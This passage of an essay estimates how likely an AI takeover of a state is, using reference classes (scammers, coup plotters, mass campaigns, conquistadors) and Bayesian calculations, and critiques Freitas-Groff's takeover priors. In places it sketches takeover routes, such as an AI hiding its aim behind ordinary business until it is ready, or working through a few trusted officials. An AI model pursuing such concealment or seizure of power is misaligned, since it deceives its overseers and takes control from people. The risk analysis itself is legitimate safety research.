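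Now suppose that ten scammers tried, and that each would have had a 10% chance if there were no bottleneck. All ten would then fail with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. With the bottleneck, they would be certain to fail. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives a new belief in the bottleneck of

0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.35) ≈ 0.74

Ten failures raise the belief from 50% to about 74%. That is a meaningful change but far from proof, because ten failures in a row would happen about a third of the time even if the belief were false.

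The same ten failures are also compatible with a high success rate. If each attempt succeeds with probability *r*, the chance that all ten fail is (1 − *r*)¹⁰, which falls to 5% when *r* is about 26%. At the usual 95% confidence, the record therefore can't rule out a success rate of up to about one in four, which is too high to be reassuring about a power-seeking AI.

The assumed 10% chance of success matters as much as the number of attempts. If each scammer would have had only a 1% chance without a bottleneck, we would have expected ten failures anyway, and they would raise the belief in a bottleneck only to about 53%. Whether the bottleneck is absolute matters much less. If it cut each scammer's chance from 10% to 1%, ten failures would raise the belief to 72% instead of 74%.

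The calculation also treats the attempts as independent. Ten swindlers who ran for office in the same stable country might all have failed for the same reason, and their ten failures would then be little more evidence than one.

### From human failures to an AI's chances

A bottleneck that stops human scammers might not stop an AI. If there is an even chance that it would, the 74% probability of a bottleneck for humans implies a 37% probability of one for AI. The table shows how the probability for AI changes with the number of attempts and the chance that a bottleneck for humans also stops an AI. As before, it assumes a 50% initial probability of a bottleneck for humans and a 10% chance of success per attempt if there is none.

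| Scammers who tried and failed | Belief in a bottleneck for humans | For AI, if the chance that it carries over is 20% | For AI, if it is 50% | For AI, if it is 90% | Highest success rate still plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 25% | 45% | Any |
| 3 | 58% | 12% | 29% | 52% | 63% |
| 10 | 74% | 15% | 37% | 67% | 26% |
| 30 | 96% | 19% | 48% | 86% | 10% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 20% | 50% | 90% | 3% |

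Ten failures raise the chance of a bottleneck for AI by only 12 points, from the 25% in the first row to 37%. The 25% comes from assuming an even chance of a bottleneck for humans and an even chance that it would carry over to AI. Suppose an AI that faced no bottleneck would have a 20% chance of taking over a state. Before looking at the scammers, its overall chance was 75% of that 20%, or 15%. Afterwards it is 63% of the 20%, or just under 13%.

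Each additional human failure should change the estimate less. Even after a million failures, if there were an even chance that the bottleneck didn't apply to AI, the AI in this example would still have a 10% chance of succeeding. Finding out whether the bottleneck applies to AI would then be much more useful than studying another spam gang.

The seven cases contain far fewer than ten failed attempts. There are two if we count both the church's party and Mavrodi's run for president as serious bids, though it is doubtful that Mavrodi's was. On these assumptions, two failures raise the probability of a bottleneck for humans from 50% to 55%, and of one for AI from 25% to 28%, so the record of scams should hardly change anyone's estimate.

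If the Bolsheviks count as people who worked through mass deception, no absolute bottleneck can exist, so the calculation has to use the weaker kind, which cuts each attempt's chance of success from 10% to 1%. One success in three attempts is about eight times as likely without such a bottleneck as with one, so the 50% belief in it would fall to 11%. But the Bolsheviks are famous because they won, and if they were the only success among 100 similar parties, the same calculation would make the bottleneck almost certain. The answer therefore depends on how many similar parties failed, but few people have heard of those parties and nobody has a full list.

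### Successful swindlers become politicians

A second problem with counting is that people may stop calling someone a swindler once he wins power. They may call him a president or a founder instead, and treat his earlier frauds as one episode in his political life. If this always happened, the record would contain no scammers who won power, however many had done so.

Relabelling only some successful scammers also weakens the evidence considerably. Suppose again that ten scammers tried and that each had a 10% chance of success without a bottleneck. If we would now classify half of any winners as politicians, the chance of finding no successful scammer in the record is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, and belief in a bottleneck rises only to 63%. If we would reclassify four winners in five, it rises to 55%.

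Denis Pushilin, the MMM organiser who became a separatist leader, is a small example, and the Spanish conquest of Mexico is a larger one. Kokotajlo, in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, points out that Hernán Cortés's expedition was illegal and that the Spanish governor sent a force twice its size to arrest him. Cortés defeated the force and recruited the survivors. After the conquest, the Spanish broke their treaties with the local peoples who had fought beside them. If Cortés had lost to the governor's men, he might be remembered as a criminal who deceived his allies.

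Researchers who study coups have met a related problem. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, compared 14 earlier lists of coups and found that several counted only attempts by the armed forces. They warn that this rule tends to favor successful coups, because civilian politicians often start a coup and the army decides later whether to join. Such a list would omit the 1962 attempt by Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, which failed for lack of military support. The rule for scammers probably has the opposite bias, because it leaves out those who succeed.

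Relabelling only partly supports the objection. Biographers and enemies examine the pasts of modern rulers, so a head of government who had begun as a large-scale fraudster would be hard to overlook. There may be some, but probably not enough to suggest that fraud is a good route to power. Relabelling is likely to have a stronger effect on the record of religious and political movements, where people disagree about what counts as deception.

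### Resistance to theft and resistance to a bid for power

Relabelling makes power look harder to get than it is. Differences in resistance make it look easier, because people defend a government much more fiercely than a stranger's savings. Cambodian officials could tolerate Prince Group for years, but a group that openly tried to replace them would have faced the police and the army at once. How easily scammers operate is therefore a poor guide to how a power-seeker would fare.

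Governments also learn from earlier challenges. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, Chenoweth (2020) describes how mass protests once often surprised authoritarian governments, which now infiltrate movements, divide them and provoke them into violence before they have broad support. Nonviolent campaigns to overthrow a government or win independence succeeded more than 40% of the time from the 1960s until about 2010. Since then, fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns and only 8% of violent ones have succeeded.

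Chenoweth nevertheless thinks changes in the movements explain more of the decline than cleverer governments do. The average nonviolent campaign of the 1990s involved 2.7% of the population at its peak, compared with 1.3% since 2010. Large movements do better because they are more likely to persuade soldiers, officials and business leaders to stop cooperating with the government. This fits what happened in Petrograd and makes the shortage of committed people look even more important.

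By the usual estimates, at least 3% of Russia's population invested in MMM, which would make its investors a large movement by this standard. But only a tiny fraction of them gathered outside its headquarters when it stopped paying. Buying a share is much easier than confronting a government, so counting everyone a scam has reached exaggerates how many would help with a bid for power.

An AI could reduce resistance by hiding its aim. If it behaved like an ordinary business or adviser for years, until it was ready to act openly, its early steps might meet no more resistance than a scam does. The Bolsheviks did something similar on a smaller scale in October 1917. But the AI would eventually have to give orders that conflicted with the government's, which would give anyone still able to resist a reason to do so.

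### How people who tried for power have fared

If scammers are a poor reference class because they seldom tried to take power, an alternative is to count people who did. Coups and mass campaigns have succeeded at much higher rates.

| Group | Attempts | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Coups, 1950–2010 (Powell and Thyne) | 457 | 50% |
| Nonviolent campaigns, 1900–2019 (Chenoweth) | 565 together with violent ones | 51% |
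| Violent campaigns, 1900–2019 (Chenoweth) | Included above | 26% |

These rates are far higher than the 10% in the example, but they would be misleading estimates for an AI. Powell and Thyne count only attempts by soldiers, officials and other members of the state, who start with offices, weapons or both. They count a coup as successful if its leaders hold power for seven days, which falls far short of decisive power. They also leave out plots that never became an open attempt, partly because governments invent plots to justify repression. This rule excludes any real conspirators whom the police caught early, and an AI that its overseers caught early would be in the same position.

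Plotters also choose when to act. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* counts 491 coup attempts since 1950, about half of them successful, and attributes the high success rate to the terrible consequences of failure. People who risk prison or death wait until they have some assurance of winning. The same data cover more than 12,000 country-years (one country observed for one year), or roughly 25 for every attempt. A given plotter's chance of ever finding a good opportunity could be much lower than 50%.

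Data on campaigns have a similar bias, because they include a movement only once it has become large. Chenoweth's figures therefore leave out would-be revolutionaries who never attracted many followers. An AI that starts with no followers would have to recruit them first, and the record of scams and cults at least covers people who started with strangers.

Kokotajlo looks at men who started with few resources but won. Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and conquered an empire of several million people in two years. Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire with 168 soldiers, told the emperor he came in peace, and took him hostage. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers when he captured ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Kokotajlo attributes their success to somewhat better technology together with better strategy and diplomacy. By the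 final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops and at least 80,000 local allies.

Kokotajlo partly answers the worry that his three successful conquests are cherry-picked. The three men came from the same corner of Europe within a few decades and attacked different societies, and he knows of few similar expeditions that failed. A commenter objects that smallpox was the main reason the conquests in the Americas succeeded. Kokotajlo at first conceded that such conquests might need a time of chaos, but he withdrew the concession after reading three long histories, and he notes that plague played no part in Albuquerque's victories. The conquests are good evidence that a small group can recruit allies against a much larger power, but because all three began with armed men, they aren't evidence that it can do so with messages alone.

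### Freitas-Groff's priors for AI takeover

None of these groups contains anything that closely resembles an advanced AI. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, an essay about artificial general intelligence (AGI) that is more capable than people in every area, Freitas-Groff tries to deal with this by collecting many reference classes and comparing the estimates they give. The results are priors, or starting estimates that a forecaster should adjust in light of more specific evidence.

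The essay gives separate priors for human extinction and for "takeover", which Freitas-Groff defines as the share of resources otherwise available to humans that AI ends up controlling. Four reference classes are relevant to takeover within 50 years.

| Reference class | What he measures | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | Share of land, living matter and other resources that the species takes | Almost 0 to 50% | 6% |
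| Governments and companies | Share of spending, assets, jobs and people under their control | 5% to 50% | 20% |
| Earlier major inventions | Chance that the invention transforms the world | 1% to 18% | 14% |
| Current AI and automation | Share of work or output that machines could take over | 34% to 69% | 31% |

Combining these classes gives an average of about 16% or 26%, depending on the kind of average. The overall range for takeover is 5% to 60%. For extinction by 2070, the priors range from one in 10,000 to one in six, with averages between 0.03% and 4%. Freitas-Groff was surprised that takeover was so much more likely than extinction. One reason for the gap is that groups have often captured other groups' resources, but humans have never gone extinct.

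His method for events that have never happened is close to the calculation about ten scammers. He picks out about ten kinds of past invention that people might have expected to wipe out humanity, none of which did. He starts from a Jeffreys prior, a standard assumption when nothing is known about a rate. After *n* failures, this gives an estimated rate of 1/(2 + 2*n*), or 4.5% for ten failures. He also reports that the highest rate the failures do not rule out at 99% confidence is 37%. The same formulas would give the same two numbers for ten scammers who had tried for power and failed.

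A 20% prior for takeover in Freitas-Groff's sense is not a 20% chance that AI will gain decisive power against its overseers' wishes. An AI could run a fifth of the economy while people still decided what it did, as they do with other machines, and Freitas-Groff says that takeover in his sense could even increase human potential. His reference class of governments and companies is also a problem because people run them, and he admits that it's hard to separate an organisation's resources from its members'.

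Choices within a reference class can matter more than the choice between classes. Humans use about half of the world's land, so if humans are the only relevant species, the estimate is 50%. Freitas-Groff also considers all eight species of great ape. Assuming the other seven took almost nothing, the average is about 6%. Dividing by all 450 or so primate species gives 0.1%. The right estimate depends on whether an advanced AI would be more like a human or a typical primate, which data on land use can't show.

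At least one of the averages also looks wrong. The average for current AI is given as 31%, but the estimates behind it range from 52% to 69%, and a weighted average should not fall below all of its inputs. The true average for that class should be higher, and the overall average probably should be too. Freitas-Groff describes the work as rough and non-academic, with many subjective choices, and asks readers not to treat it as definitive.

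He concludes that a wide range of probabilities fits the historical record, so "the playing field for reference class tennis is large". But he thinks the exercise makes extreme views harder to hold. Someone has to rely heavily on what humans did to large animals to get a very high chance of extinction, and has to ignore most of the other classes to dismiss the risk altogether.

### Picking a class, averaging, or studying the obstacles

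*Inside outside view* describes an older dispute about how much weight such records deserve. The economist Robin Hanson argued that forecasts about the distant future should start from a class of similar cases. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, replied that this leads to "reference class tennis", in which each side keeps proposing a different class. The experiments that support Hanson's approach concern much more familiar events. In one of them, students who pictured their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. The other students expected to finish four days before, and both groups finished three days before. Last year's shopping is an excellent guide to this year's, but it is much less obvious that a Russian pyramid scheme is a good guide to an AI.

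Using a single reference class is reasonable only when the new case resembles its members in whatever caused their outcomes. Scammers may be a good class for an AI with narrow aims, but they are a poor one for an AI that wants control of a state. Coup plotters have tried to take such control, but most of them had soldiers. Choosing either class requires a judgement about which differences matter, and that judgement isn't visible in the resulting number.

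Averaging across reference classes reduces the error from choosing one badly, but the weights are judgements too. Giving equal weight to scammers at 0%, coup plotters at 50% and conquistadors at 100% produces 50%, a figure that mostly depends on which groups were included. The type of average also matters. For newly capable species, Freitas-Groff's arithmetic average is 6%, but his geometric average of the same data, which gives much more influence to the very small estimates, is 0.014%. The arithmetic average is over 400 times the geometric one.

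Basing the estimate on the obstacles avoids having to decide what an AI most resembles. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone who relies on mass deception must do four things to take over a state: pay for and staff the operation, get enough people's attention, persuade those who listen, and turn the resulting favours into control. If a human has a one in five chance at each step, the chance of completing all four is 0.2⁴, or one in 625. An AI might find staffing and persuasion easy. If it were certain to manage both steps, its chance would be 0.2², or one in 25.

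The AI's chance is 25 times the human's but still only 4%, because the remaining steps are as hard as before. Scammers' failures would then be accurate evidence about people but would greatly understate the risk from AI. Someone who looked only at the AI's advantages would overstate that risk.

One weakness of this method is that the steps may not be independent. A war like Russia's in 1917 can make people listen and also leave the government without loyal troops. If one crisis got the AI past both remaining steps, its chance would be 20% instead of 4%. The list may also omit obstacles that no scammer got far enough to meet, or routes that avoid the listed ones. For example, an AI that a few ministers trusted would hardly need the public's attention. The method can also make any outcome look unlikely if the outcome is divided into enough steps.

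The obstacles still seem the best place to start, because researchers can study each one separately. They can measure whether a model holds people's attention, as Velez and colleagues did, without first agreeing on whether an AI is more like a spammer or a Bolshevik. The same approach improves the earlier calculation, which used a guess of one half for the chance that a limit on humans also limits an AI. That chance is probably higher than one half for an AI that had to build a mass following, since attention and committed followers would mostly still be scarce, and probably much lower for an AI that worked through a handful of officials.

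Reference classes are useful for checking an estimate based on the obstacles to taking power. If the estimated chance of success for a well-prepared attempt were only one in a million, the frequency of successful coups would be a good reason to look for a mistake. There would also be reason to look for one if the estimate were 50% for an AI with no allies or protection, given the long record of people who wrote to millions of strangers and gained hardly any followers.
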